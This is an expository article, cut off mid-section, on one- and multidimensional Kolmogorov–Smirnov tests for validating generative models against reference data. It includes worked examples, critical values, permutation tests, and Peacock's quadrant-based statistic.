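# Multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for comparing a model's outputs with a reference distribution

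## The two-sample problem and the one-dimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data points are compatible with a single distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, based on work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov in the 1930s, is one of the most widely used, and it applies to data with a single variable. It compares the share of each sample that lies at or below a given value, and measures disagreement by the largest difference over all values. Multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests extend this idea to data with two or more variables. The statistician Peter Bickel proposed one in 1969, and astronomers, physicists and computer scientists have proposed others since the 1980s.

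One use of such tests is to check generative models, which learn from data and then produce new data points. The ultimate goal of such a model, according to *PTED* (2026), which presents software for two-sample testing, is to produce new data from the same distribution as its training data. In particle physics, for instance, a fast neural network may replace a slow but accurate simulator. To check the network, we compare its outputs with a reference sample, drawn from real data or a trusted simulator, whose distribution they should match. Both samples are finite, so they would differ a little even if the network were perfect. The test assesses whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

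### The vocabulary of testing

The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model and the reference have the same distribution. The tester chooses a threshold and a test statistic, which is a number computed from both samples that tends to be larger when the distributions differ more. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic reaches the threshold.

The test can go wrong in two ways, which *Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) defines for the case of a generator under test. A false positive, or type I error, is a rejection when the null hypothesis is true. The tester fixes its probability α in advance, often at 5%. A false negative, or type II error, is a failure to reject when the distributions do differ. The power of the test is the probability that it detects the difference, which is 1 − β, where β is the probability of a false negative. Power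 depends on how the distributions differ, so a test can have high power against a shifted average and almost none against a missing tail.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the model is correct, and a large p-value from a test with little power is poor evidence that the model is good.

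Computing a p-value requires knowing the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis. A few statistics have a formula for it, but a permutation test doesn't need one. If both samples come from the same distribution, every other way of assigning the labels "model" and "reference" to the pooled points was as likely as the actual one, so the test can shuffle the labels repeatedly and recompute the statistic each time. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) gives the steps for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov case: pool the two samples, randomly draw as many points as the first sample had, without replacement, treat the rest as the second sample, and compute the statistic for this pair. After s rounds, the p-value is the real statistic's rank among all s + 1 values, counted from the largest, divided by s + 1. If the real statistic ranks 20th after 999 shuffles, the p-value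 is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

A permutation test controls the false-positive rate exactly, at any sample size and for any statistic, as long as the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reshuffling them does not change the probabilities. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) calls this control the key property of the method and adds that power is a separate and harder matter. A useless statistic still gives valid p-values, but the test will rarely reject the null hypothesis.

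### The statistic, by hand

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, of a distribution gives for each value x the probability of a result at or below x. A sample has an empirical CDF, which is the share of its points at or below x. Drawn as a graph, it is a staircase that starts at 0, climbs by 1/n at each of the n points, and ends at 1. Write F(x) for the reference sample's staircase and G(x) for the model's. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

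D = max over all x of |F(x) − G(x)|

In this example, the four reference points are 0.8, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.7, and the four model outputs are 1.3, 4.2, 5.0 and 6.6. In sorted order they give the following.

| x | Belongs to | F(x), reference | G(x), model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | reference | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1.3 | model | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1.9 | reference | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2.4 | reference | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
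| 3.7 | reference | 4/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4.2 | model | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 5.0 | model | 4/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 6.6 | model | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 |

The largest gap is at 3.7, so D = 0.75. There are only 70 ways to assign four labels of each kind to the eight points, few enough to check them all. Two of these separate the samples completely and give D = 1, and another 14 give D = 0.75. The p-value is therefore 16/70, about 0.23. The test does not come close to rejecting, even though D looks large and three of the four model outputs exceed every reference point.

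In 1952, Gnedenko and Korolyuk found a general formula for such counts when both samples have size n. *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* (Wei and Dudley, 2011) uses it to show that four points per sample is the smallest equal size at which the test can reject at the 5% level. Complete separation of the samples has a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, with four points in each, but 2/20, or 0.10, with three.

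When the samples are larger, listing every labelling is impractical, but a computer can still count them. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values …* (Viehmann, 2021) describes the standard method. The pooled points, taken from smallest to largest, define a walk from one corner of a square to the opposite corner. Each point from one sample is a step of 1/n to the right, and each point from the other is a step of 1/m upwards. D measures how far the walk strays from the diagonal. Among walks that stay inside a corridor around the diagonal, the number reaching a grid position is the sum of the numbers reaching the positions to its left and below it, so repeated addition gives the total.

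### Why one dimension is easy

The hand calculation was easy because the values of a single variable have one sorted order, which points in several dimensions do not. As Jacobs and Phillips (2025) describe in *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, a program can sort the points, scan them from smallest to largest while tracking the share of each sample passed so far, and record the largest gap between the two shares. Sorting takes nearly all the time, so samples of a million points are practical.

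The scan can also skip the values between data points, because neither staircase changes there and the gap stays constant. The maximum gap therefore always occurs at a data point, so eight checks were enough for eight points.

The gap between the two samples at any x is also the same whichever end one counts from, because the share of a sample above x is one minus the share at or below x. In the example, no reference points and three quarters of the model outputs lie above 3.7, again a gap of 0.75. Lopes, Reid and Hobson (2007), in *The two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, list this independence of direction as one of the advantages of the one-dimensional test.

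The test's most valuable property is that, for continuous data, the p-value can be computed without knowing the underlying distribution. D depends only on the order of the labels along the line, so taking logarithms of positive data or changing from metres to feet leaves it unchanged. If the common distribution is continuous, ties have probability zero, and under the null hypothesis every sequence of labels is equally likely. The count of 16 in 70 therefore holds for heights, incomes and particle energies alike. Statisticians call such a test distribution-free, and it means that one table of critical values serves for all continuous data. This argument fails for discrete data with ties, but the permutation version of the test still applies.

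### Critical values and guarantees

Smirnov worked out in 1939 what happens as both samples grow. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that D·√(nm/(n+m)) is at least z approaches

2·[exp(−2z²) − exp(−8z²) + exp(−18z²) − …]

For small p-values the first term is practically the whole sum. Setting 2·exp(−2z²) equal to 0.05 gives z = 1.358, and so the usual large-sample rule is to reject at the 5% level when

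D > 1.358·√((n+m)/(nm))

The threshold is 0.19 with 100 points in each sample, 0.061 with 1,000, and about 0.019 with 10,000. With 10,000, the two samples' shares must differ by nearly two percentage points somewhere along the line to reach the threshold. The threshold depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. With 500 reference points and 10,000 model outputs it is 0.062, and adding more outputs could not bring it below 0.061.

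How far one can trust a limit at finite sample sizes is another matter. Hodges, who studied samples of 12 against 13 to 18 points in 1957, called the approximation "highly inaccurate", and *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) repeats the warning that it can be poor for finite samples. (In the example above it is not bad: 0.21 against the exact 0.23.) What one would like is a guarantee, and for one sample against a known distribution Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz supplied it in 1956. If n points come from a distribution with CDF F, and Fₙ is their empirical CDF, then for every n and every ε > 0

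P(max over all x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The constant 2 is due to Massart, who proved in 1990 that it suffices.

Jacobs and Phillips explain that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound is remarkable because it covers all values of x at once, yet is the same expression as a textbook bound for a single x. For one fixed x, each data point either falls at or below x or does not, like a biased coin toss, and the textbook bound on coin tosses gives 2·exp(−2nε²). A cruder way to cover all x is to place 2/ε checkpoints along the line with probability ε/2 between neighbours, require an error of at most ε/2 at each, and add up the chances of failure. Guaranteeing an estimate of the whole CDF to within 0.02 with 95% probability takes about 41,500 points with the checkpoint argument, but only about 4,600 with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound.

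For two samples, the corresponding bound on the p-value is 2·exp(−2D²·nm/(n+m)), which for equal sizes is 2·exp(−nD²). Wei and Dudley proved that the bound holds for equal sizes if and only if n is at least 458. For smaller n, the constant 2 has to be slightly larger, and 2.16863 is enough for n ≥ 4. The example with D = 0.75 determines this constant, since 2.16863·exp(−2.25) comes to 16/70. They have no general proof for unequal sizes, but a computer search up to 200 points per sample found exceptions only where both samples had three points or fewer. At n = m = 10,000, the threshold of 0.019 therefore guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

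D also estimates the largest gap between the two underlying CDFs. No generative model is perfect, so with enough points the test will reject nearly all of them, and the size of the gap then matters more than whether the test rejects. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) extends the bound to distributions that differ. For 10,000 outputs and a reference whose CDF is known exactly, D is within 0.014 of the true gap with at least 95% probability.

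The test is less sensitive to differences in the tails than near the median, which sample-size formulas don't show. Chance fluctuations in an empirical CDF have a variance proportional to F(x)·(1 − F(x)), which is largest at the median and approaches zero in the tails, but the test applies the same threshold everywhere. Harrison, Sutton and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* that the test is therefore good at detecting shifts of the median and worse at detecting changes in spread. For example, if a model never produces the lowest 1% of the reference distribution but is otherwise right, the largest gap between the true CDFs is 0.01. This is about half the threshold for 10,000 points in each sample, so the model will usually pass.

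### What fails in two dimensions

Lopes and colleagues mention the neutrinos detected from Supernova 1987A, each with an arrival time and an energy. The CDF for such data is still the probability that both coordinates are at or below a given pair of values. But the data no longer have a single sorted order to scan, because one neutrino can arrive earlier than another and have a higher energy.

In two or more dimensions, the direction of counting also matters. A dividing point splits the plane into four quadrants, and the share of points in the lower left does not determine the share in the upper right. Lopes and colleagues count 2^d − 1 independent ways to define a cumulative distribution function in d dimensions, and these can give different largest gaps between the same two samples.

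In two or more dimensions, checking only the data points can miss the largest difference between the two empirical CDFs. Suppose the reference sample is (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the model's outputs are (3, 3) and (4, 4). The CDFs differ by at most 1/2 at these four points. At (1, 1), which is not a data point, they differ by 1, because both reference points lie at or below it in each coordinate and neither output does. The maximum can occur at any combination of observed coordinates, and n points in d dimensions have n^d combinations. In *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, Rolke (2026) considers checking them all infeasible even for modest n and d.

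Perhaps the most awkward problem with the multidimensional versions is that they lose the distribution-free property, which Harrison and colleagues list as a notable deficit. Even when the null hypothesis is true, the statistic's distribution depends on the distribution that generated the data. Ranking each coordinate separately removes the effect of each variable's units and distribution shape, but not the dependence between the variables. If two variables always rise together, the points lie along one rising curve and the largest gap between the CDFs behaves as it does in one dimension. If they are independent, the points spread over the plane, so a gap can arise by chance in more places and the largest gap is typically bigger. A critical value that is correct for the first kind of data therefore produces too many false positives on the second.

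## Why testing one variable at a time misses differences

Running the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each variable separately avoids these difficulties with multidimensional tests, but it compares only the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of each variable taken alone. A generative model can get every marginal distribution right and still misrepresent the joint distribution, which describes all the variables together, including how they depend on each other.

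A simple model could shuffle the weight column in a table of people's heights and weights. Each column would still hold the same numbers, so the KS statistic would be exactly zero for both. But taller people would no longer tend to weigh more, and some rows would combine heights and weights that are barely possible for a person. Any method that scores synthetic tables column by column would rate the shuffled table as perfect.

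Grossi and colleagues compared tests by partially shuffling data. In one case they drew samples of 50,000 points from a mixture of normal distributions with 20 correlated variables, then independently shuffled a fraction ε of the entries in each column. The average of the 20 KS statistics typically stayed below its 5% threshold even at ε = 1, when shuffling had removed all the correlation. It crossed the threshold only just beyond ε = 1, where their procedure also starts to stretch the variables, which changes the marginals. A similar average over random directions crossed its threshold at ε = 0.023.

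### Two normal variables

Suppose that X and Y are each standard normal in both the reference distribution and the model's outputs, but their correlation is +0.8 in the reference and −0.8 in the model. Because each variable on its own has the same distribution in both, a KS test on either one will reject about 5% of the time at the 5% level, however many points there are.

The difference is obvious from the share of points for which both variables are negative. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, this probability is

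P(X < 0 and Y < 0) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This follows from writing Y as ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is standard normal and independent of X. The point (X, Z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability of a wedge with its tip there is its angle divided by 360°. X < 0 and Y < 0 each define half of the plane, and the two halves overlap in a wedge of 180° − arccos(ρ). For ρ = +0.8 the wedge is 143.1° wide and has probability 0.398. For ρ = −0.8 it is 36.9° wide and has probability 0.102.

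About 398 of 1,000 reference points fall in the lower left quadrant, compared with about 102 of 1,000 model outputs. The difference in proportions, 0.295, is also the largest gap between the two joint CDFs, because the CDF at a point rises with ρ at a rate equal to the joint density there, and for every ρ that density is highest at the origin.

### How large a hidden gap can be

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give the limits on a joint CDF when the marginals are fixed. If F₁ and F₂ are the CDFs of the two variables, their joint CDF F must satisfy

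max(F₁(x) + F₂(y) − 1, 0) ≤ F(x, y) ≤ min(F₁(x), F₂(y))

The upper bound holds because two events cannot both happen more often than either one does. For the lower bound, suppose that X ≤ x has probability 0.7 and Y ≤ y has probability 0.6. They fail with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, so at least one fails with probability at most 0.7, and both hold with probability at least 0.3.

At the point where both variables equal their medians, the bounds on the joint CDF are 0 and 1/2. Two distributions can therefore have identical marginals and joint CDFs that differ by 1/2. This is the largest possible difference for two variables with the same marginals, since the bounds are closer together everywhere else.

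*Copulas farthest from independence in quadratic Wasserstein distance* (2026) describes the two distributions that reach these bounds when each variable is uniform between 0 and 1. One is spread evenly along the diagonal of the unit square where the variables are equal, and the other along the diagonal where they add up to 1. The probability that both variables are at or below 1/2 is 1/2 for the first distribution and 0 for the second, because the only such point on the second diagonal is its midpoint, which has probability zero. The formula in the normal example gives the same extremes, 1/2 at ρ = +1 and 0 at ρ = −1.

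With more variables, the hidden gap can be larger. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the bounds for d variables. The upper bound is still the smallest of the marginal CDFs, and the lower bound is their sum minus (d − 1), or zero if that is negative. The gap can therefore reach 1 − 1/d.

For three variables, two simple models reach this limit of 2/3. The first draws a single uniform number between 0 and 1 and uses it for all three variables. The second picks one variable at random, draws it from the top third of the range, and draws the other two from the bottom two thirds. Every variable is uniform in both models, but the probability that all three are at or below 2/3 is 2/3 in the first model and zero in the second. For ten variables, the same construction gives a gap of 0.9.

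### Why checking pairs is not enough

Also comparing every pair of variables, or at least their correlations, would catch the examples so far, but it can still miss differences that involve three or more variables.

Suppose the reference distribution is uniform over a cube in which x, y and z each run from −1 to 1. The planes x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0 divide the cube into eight octants. The model spreads its points evenly over the four octants in which an even number of coordinates are negative, and leaves the other four empty.

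| Signs of x, y, z | Share of reference | Share of model |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| + − − | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| − + − | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| − − + | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| each of the other four | 1/8 | 0 |

If we ignore z, the occupied octants have the signs ++, +−, −+ and −− for x and y, each once. The model's points therefore cover the x–y square uniformly, just as the reference does. The same is true of the other two pairs of variables. All the one- and two-variable distributions and the correlations match exactly, yet every octant's share of the points differs from the reference by 1/8.

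A test that counts points in the octants around the centre would find this difference. For a dividing point at (x, y, z), the gap in every octant is (1 − |x|)(1 − |y|)(1 − |z|)/8, so it shrinks as the dividing point moves away from the centre. With d variables, the same construction makes any d − 1 of them look uniform, and each orthant's share is off by 1/2^d, which is less than 0.001 for ten variables.

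An ordinary KS test on a single variable could detect this difference if the tester knew which quantity to compute. The product xyz is always positive in the model and positive only half the time in the reference, so a test on the product would have a gap of 0.5 to detect. But a tester usually doesn't know how the model has failed, and so doesn't know to test the product.

Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) give similar advice in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review for physicists. They describe plots of single variables and of pairs as the usual first check and the easiest to interpret. But they warn that as the number of variables grows, errors may involve dependence among several variables that plots of one or two don't show, so they recommend formal high-dimensional tests.

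### The Cherenkov-ring experiment

Hagen, Strube and colleagues (2020), in *A Proposed High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, tested this on a simulated particle detector. A charged particle emits a cone of light, called Cherenkov light, when it moves through quartz faster than light does. The simulated detector was a block of quartz 20 cm high whose bottom face recorded each photon's position (x and y) and arrival time without error. One sample came from a particle travelling straight down the middle. The other was a background of photons that left the top face in all directions, spread uniformly over time.

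The two samples had almost identical histograms of x, y and arrival time, but the cone and the background looked clearly different in a three-dimensional plot.

The researchers then measured how many points per sample each method needed to reach a p-value of 0.05, using permutation tests with 100 shuffles and repeating each trial 25 times. Their own test, ddKS, which counts points in the eight octants around each data point, needed about 5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, needed 15 to 20 when they estimated it from histograms. The one-dimensional KS tests needed more than 20. One of these added up the KS statistics for the three axes, and another first combined pairs of coordinates into distances.

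The ranking is more informative than the exact numbers. Five points per sample is only one more than the minimum ddKS needs to reject at the 5% level. If the histograms had matched perfectly, the test that adds up the three axes would have had no real power at any sample size, so its rejections must have come from small differences in the marginals or from chance.

A harder version compared two cones, with angles of 15° and 20°, against a broad background of photons from radioactive contamination throughout a much larger volume of quartz. ddKS needed about 100 points per sample to reject the null hypothesis, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence needed about 125. A coarser version of the divergence, with only three bins per variable, never rejected it.

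Hagen and colleagues chose both datasets to illustrate the weakness of one-dimensional comparisons, so the results don't show how often real models fail in ways these comparisons miss. They argue that generative models are especially at risk because a model might learn an easier distribution than the true one, and one-dimensional tests would then make it look more skilful than it is.

A follow-up by Hagen, Jackson and colleagues (2021), *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, used an example in which the marginals match exactly. One sample lies along the diagonal of a cube from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and the other fills the cube uniformly. The largest gap between the joint CDFs is 0.385, at the point where all three coordinates equal 0.577. ddKS needed fewer than 20 points per sample to reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, whereas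 a test using the largest of the three one-variable KS statistics needed very many.

### What other directions can reveal

One-dimensional tests can detect all of these differences if we apply them along other directions. To project data onto a direction, we replace each point with its position along a line, which is a weighted sum of its coordinates. In the normal example, the sum X + Y has variance 2 + 2ρ, which is 3.6 for the reference and 0.4 for the model. The largest gap between the CDFs of the two sums is 0.24. With 100 points in each sample, a KS test rejects when the largest gap between the sample CDFs exceeds about 0.19, so a test on the sum has a good chance of rejecting.

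The same idea works for the cube. In the reference, x + y + z is positive half the time. In the model, the sum is always positive in the octant where all three coordinates are positive. In the other three occupied octants, the sum is positive only when the positive coordinate is larger than the combined size of the two negative ones, which happens one time in six. The model's total probability of a positive sum is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 3/8, and the gap is again 1/8.

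The Cramér–Wold theorem, from 1936, states that two distributions with the same projection onto every line are identical, so different distributions must differ along at least one direction (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2022, *A Cramér–Wold Theorem for Elliptical Distributions*). The proof uses the characteristic function, which assigns to each vector ξ the average of exp(i ξ·x) over the distribution and uniquely identifies the distribution. For a given ξ, the product ξ·x depends only on the position of x along the direction of ξ, so if two distributions have the same projection onto a line through the origin, their characteristic functions agree everywhere on that line. These lines cover the whole space, so if the projections agree on all of them, the characteristic functions agree everywhere and the distributions are the same.

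Testing one variable at a time compares distributions only along the directions of the axes. Adding a few more fixed directions can still miss differences. Fraiman and colleagues cite earlier constructions showing that, for any finite list of directions, there is a normal distribution and a different distribution that have the same projections onto every direction in the list.

A finite list of directions can be enough if we know more about the distributions. Fraiman and colleagues prove this for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and Student's t. For d variables, d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen directions suffice, and no smaller number does. This is also the number of distinct entries in a covariance matrix. One such list is each variable alone and the sum of each pair, which gives 3 directions for two variables and 210 for twenty.

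Both distributions have to be elliptical, though, and a generative model's outputs may not be. The list fails in the cube example. For three variables it contains x, y, z, x + y, x + z and y + z, and the model matches the reference along all six because none of them involves more than two variables.

Projecting the data onto a random direction is safer than testing one variable at a time. *Weak Convergence from Projections Along a Positive-Measure Set of Directions* (Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik, 2026) represents directions as points on a sphere. It proves that two distributions are identical if their projections agree over any part of the sphere with positive area, provided that the projections have finite moments of all orders and are determined by those moments. Bounded data always meet this condition. If two such distributions differ, the directions that hide the difference have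 a total area of zero, so the projections onto a randomly chosen direction will differ with probability 1.

The difference may still be too small to detect. In the normal example, the largest gap along a direction 5° from the x-axis is 0.034. The KS threshold falls to that level only with more than 3,000 points per sample, whereas about 63 are enough for the gap along the diagonal. Tests that average over many random directions depend less on any single draw, but they also average the informative directions with the uninformative ones.

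### The cost of running many tests

Testing each variable separately also raises the overall chance of a false positive. With 20 independent variables, each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one test rejects a perfect model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K. The chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the K separate chances, and so at most α, however the variables depend on each other. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) chose the correction for this reason in *Failing Loudly*, a study of how to detect changes in the data that a machine-learning system receives. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also uses it with one KS test per variable as a baseline, citing its simplicity and conservatism.

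Correcting for many tests requires only a modest increase in the threshold, because the KS test's p-value falls steeply as the gap grows. For 20 tests, the constant in the threshold rises from 1.358 to 1.828, and it takes about 1.8 times as many points to bring the threshold back down to its old value. For 784 tests, one for each pixel of a small image, it takes about 2.8 times as many.

When the variables are strongly dependent, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. If all 20 variables were copies of each other, the 20 tests would all be the same test. A permutation test can account for this dependence by using the largest of the K statistics as a single statistic and shuffling the labels of whole data points, which preserves the dependence between variables. Hagen and colleagues (2021) used this approach for their one-dimensional comparison.

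Neither method helps the tests detect dependence that the marginals don't show. But many real changes affect the marginals, and then one-variable tests can do well. Rabanser and colleagues altered two standard image collections, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing many examples of one class. They compared one KS test per variable, with the Bonferroni correction, against maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all the variables at once. They ran both on the raw pixels and on several shorter summaries of each image.

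The researchers were surprised that testing one variable at a time worked about as well as the multivariate test. With 1,000 test images, the best version of the one-variable approach detected 70% of the changes, and the best version of the multivariate test detected 61%. On raw pixels, the figures were 54% and 55%. The one-variable approach even found a real difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

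These results are less reassuring for generative models. Noise and rotation change the values of individual pixels and don't tend to preserve single-variable distributions. But a generative model is trained to imitate the reference data, and single-variable distributions are often the easiest part to imitate, so the errors that remain after training may lie mostly in how the variables depend on each other.

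## Peacock's test: comparing counts in every quadrant

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare all the variables at once through a joint CDF, but two or more variables have several possible joint CDFs. In 1983 the astronomer John Peacock proposed using all of them and keeping the largest gap between the two distributions. Bickel's 1969 test used only one, which is enough in principle to tell any two distributions apart. Researchers still disagree about which choice is better.

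### Several ways to accumulate probability

With one variable, we can add up probability from the left, as P(X ≤ x), or from the right, as P(X > x). With two, we can start from either end of each variable, which gives four combinations. In their paper on the R package *fasano.franceschini.test*, Puritz, Ness-Cohn and Braun (2023) treat these as four possible cumulative distribution functions, one for each quadrant around the dividing point. Each further variable doubles the number, so d variables have 2^d.

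At any dividing point, a sample's shares in the 2^d orthants add up to 1, so the last share follows from the others and only 2^d − 1 of the functions are independent. That means one function for a single variable, three for two variables and seven for three. With a single variable, the two differences are always equal in size, so the direction of counting doesn't matter. With two variables, the four differences still add up to zero, but their sizes can be quite unequal.

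Suppose a survey asks two yes-or-no questions, coded 0 for no and 1 for yes. In the reference sample, a quarter of people answer no to both and three quarters answer yes to both. In the model's output, everyone says yes to exactly one question, half to the first and half to the second. The last column gives the largest gap over all dividing points when we count from that corner.

| Counting from | Answers in that corner | Reference | Model | Largest gap |
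|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower left | no, no | 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| upper left | no, yes | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| lower right | yes, no | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| upper right | yes, yes | 3/4 | 0 | 0.75 |

A tester who used only the ordinary joint CDF would measure a gap of 0.25, but would measure 0.75 from the same answers if the survey had coded yes as 0 and no as 1.

The share in the upper right quadrant is related to the joint CDF F and the marginal CDFs F₁ and F₂ by

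P(X > x and Y > y) = 1 − F₁(x) − F₂(y) + F(x, y)

The gap in that quadrant therefore combines the gap in the joint CDF with the gaps in the two marginals. In two dimensions, if a model has exactly the right marginals but the wrong dependence, the marginal gaps are zero and the difference between the samples has the same size in all four quadrants, so the direction of counting doesn't matter. It matters in the survey because the marginals differ too. A quarter of the reference sample answers no to each question, compared with half of the model's output.

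### Peacock's procedure

Peacock's paper was about testing two-dimensional data in astronomy, such as positions on the sky. One question at the time was whether quasars, the very bright cores of some distant galaxies, tend to appear close to nearer galaxies. The researchers He, Cannon and Peacock examined this in a search for quasars in the direction of the Virgo cluster of galaxies. The lines of sight to two confirmed quasars passed close to galaxies, within 4 and 11 kiloparsecs at the cluster's assumed distance. But a few close pairs can arise by chance, and they found no conclusive evidence of an association, although the quasar candidates were unevenly distributed. *Quasars in the Virgo Cluster Region* (He, 1986) describes applying the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method to this question and finding at most weak evidence of an association on a scale of about one degree.

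For two samples of points in the plane, Peacock's procedure is as follows.

1. List every x value and every y value that occurs in either sample.
2. Combine each x value with each y value. Every combination is a dividing point, whether or not a data point lies there.
3. Split the plane at each dividing point, and find the share of each sample in each of the four quadrants.
4. Subtract one sample's share from the other's in each quadrant. The Peacock statistic is the largest absolute difference over all quadrants and all dividing points.

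With 100 points in each sample and no ties, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 dividing points and 160,000 differences, four at each point. No other dividing point could give a larger gap, because the contents of a quadrant change only when one of its edges crosses a data point. A popular later version by Fasano and Franceschini saves time by splitting the plane only at the data points. Software does not always make clear which version it uses, but in the documentation for the R function *peacock2*, Xiao (2019) states that the function follows Peacock's original definition and not the more widely used variant.

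### An example with eight points

Suppose the reference sample is (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the model's outputs are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). As x increases, y increases in the reference sample but decreases in the outputs. Both samples have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on each axis, so the KS statistic is 0 for both x and y.

The samples share their coordinates, so there are only 16 dividing points here. We can use the one at (2, 2) as an example, counting any point on a dividing line as on the lower or left side.

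| Quadrant at (2, 2) | Reference points | Model outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower left | (1, 1), (2, 2) | none | 0.5 |
| upper left | none | (1, 4), (2, 3) | 0.5 |
| lower right | none | (3, 2), (4, 1) | 0.5 |
| upper right | (3, 3), (4, 4) | none | 0.5 |

The four gaps are equal because the marginals match. This holds at all 16 dividing points, so one number per point is enough.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
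|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| y = 2 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| y = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The largest entry is 2/4, so the Peacock statistic is 0.5. The top row and the right-hand column contain only zeros because the dividing point lies at the edge of the data. At y = 4, for instance, every point is at or below the horizontal line, so the comparison involves x alone. Because the Peacock statistic includes these single-variable comparisons, it can never be smaller than the KS statistic of either variable.

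A gap of 0.5 is not significant with so few points. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight points as the reference, at least six give a gap this large, so a permutation test has a p-value of at least 6/70, or about 0.086. In a similar example in Xiao's documentation, samples of six and eight points drawn from the same normal distribution give a statistic of 0.54. If each diagonal had 50 points, the two KS statistics would still be 0 and the Peacock statistic would still be 0.5, but a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

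Lopes and colleagues used this kind of data to criticise the two-dimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in ROOT, a data-analysis package popular with particle physicists. The version they examined ran one test for each coordinate and averaged the two resulting probabilities. They pointed out that it would completely fail to distinguish two samples that had the same x values and nearly the same y values in a different order.

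Real differences often show up in a single variable, though. In *Computationally efficient algorithms for the two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, Lopes, Hobson and Reid simulated the tracks of particles called muons in a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, once with every part of the detector in its ideal position and once with small misalignments. They recorded each track's direction and a measure of how well it fitted the detector's readings. With 8,192 tracks in each sample, the KS statistic was 0.0063 for direction and 0.0818 for quality of fit. The Peacock statistic, which used both variables, was 0.0834. This was nearly the same as for quality of fit alone, so the 2D comparison added very little for these data.

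### The general formula

In d dimensions, a sign pattern s = (s₁, …, s_d) identifies each orthant. Each sign is +1 if the orthant lies above the dividing point in that coordinate, and −1 if it lies below. Puritz and colleagues write the orthant at dividing point z as

O_s(z) = all points y for which s_k·(y_k − z_k) > 0 in every coordinate k

In the plane, the pattern (+1, +1) is the upper right quadrant and (−1, +1) is the upper left. If A_s(z) and B_s(z) are the shares of the reference sample and the model's outputs in this orthant, the Peacock statistic is

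D = max over all z and s of |A_s(z) − B_s(z)|

Here z runs over all combinations of observed coordinates, and s over all 2^d sign patterns. The strict inequality leaves out any point that lies exactly on a dividing line or plane. In continuous data, at most d points lie on these boundaries for any given z, so counting them hardly changes the statistic in large samples. In the eight-point example, the statistic is 0.5 whether or not we count them.

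Astronomers have also used the test in three dimensions. *Three-Dimensional Distributions of Type II Cepheids and Anomalous Cepheids* (2018) compares where different kinds of pulsating stars lie in the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, to help judge whether the stars belong to an old or a young population. Because each star has three coordinates, the statistic requires eight pairs of cumulative distribution functions. *A comparative study of host galaxy properties between Fast Radio Bursts* (2020) applies a multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to galaxy properties rather than positions, comparing galaxies that produce short bursts of radio waves with those that host events such as exploding stars.

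### The case for a single direction

Bickel's paper, *A Distribution Free Version of the Smirnov Two Sample Test* (1969), took the simpler course of comparing the ordinary joint CDFs. Jacobs and Phillips use the same definition for the distance they call dKS:

dKS = max over all z of |F(z) − G(z)|

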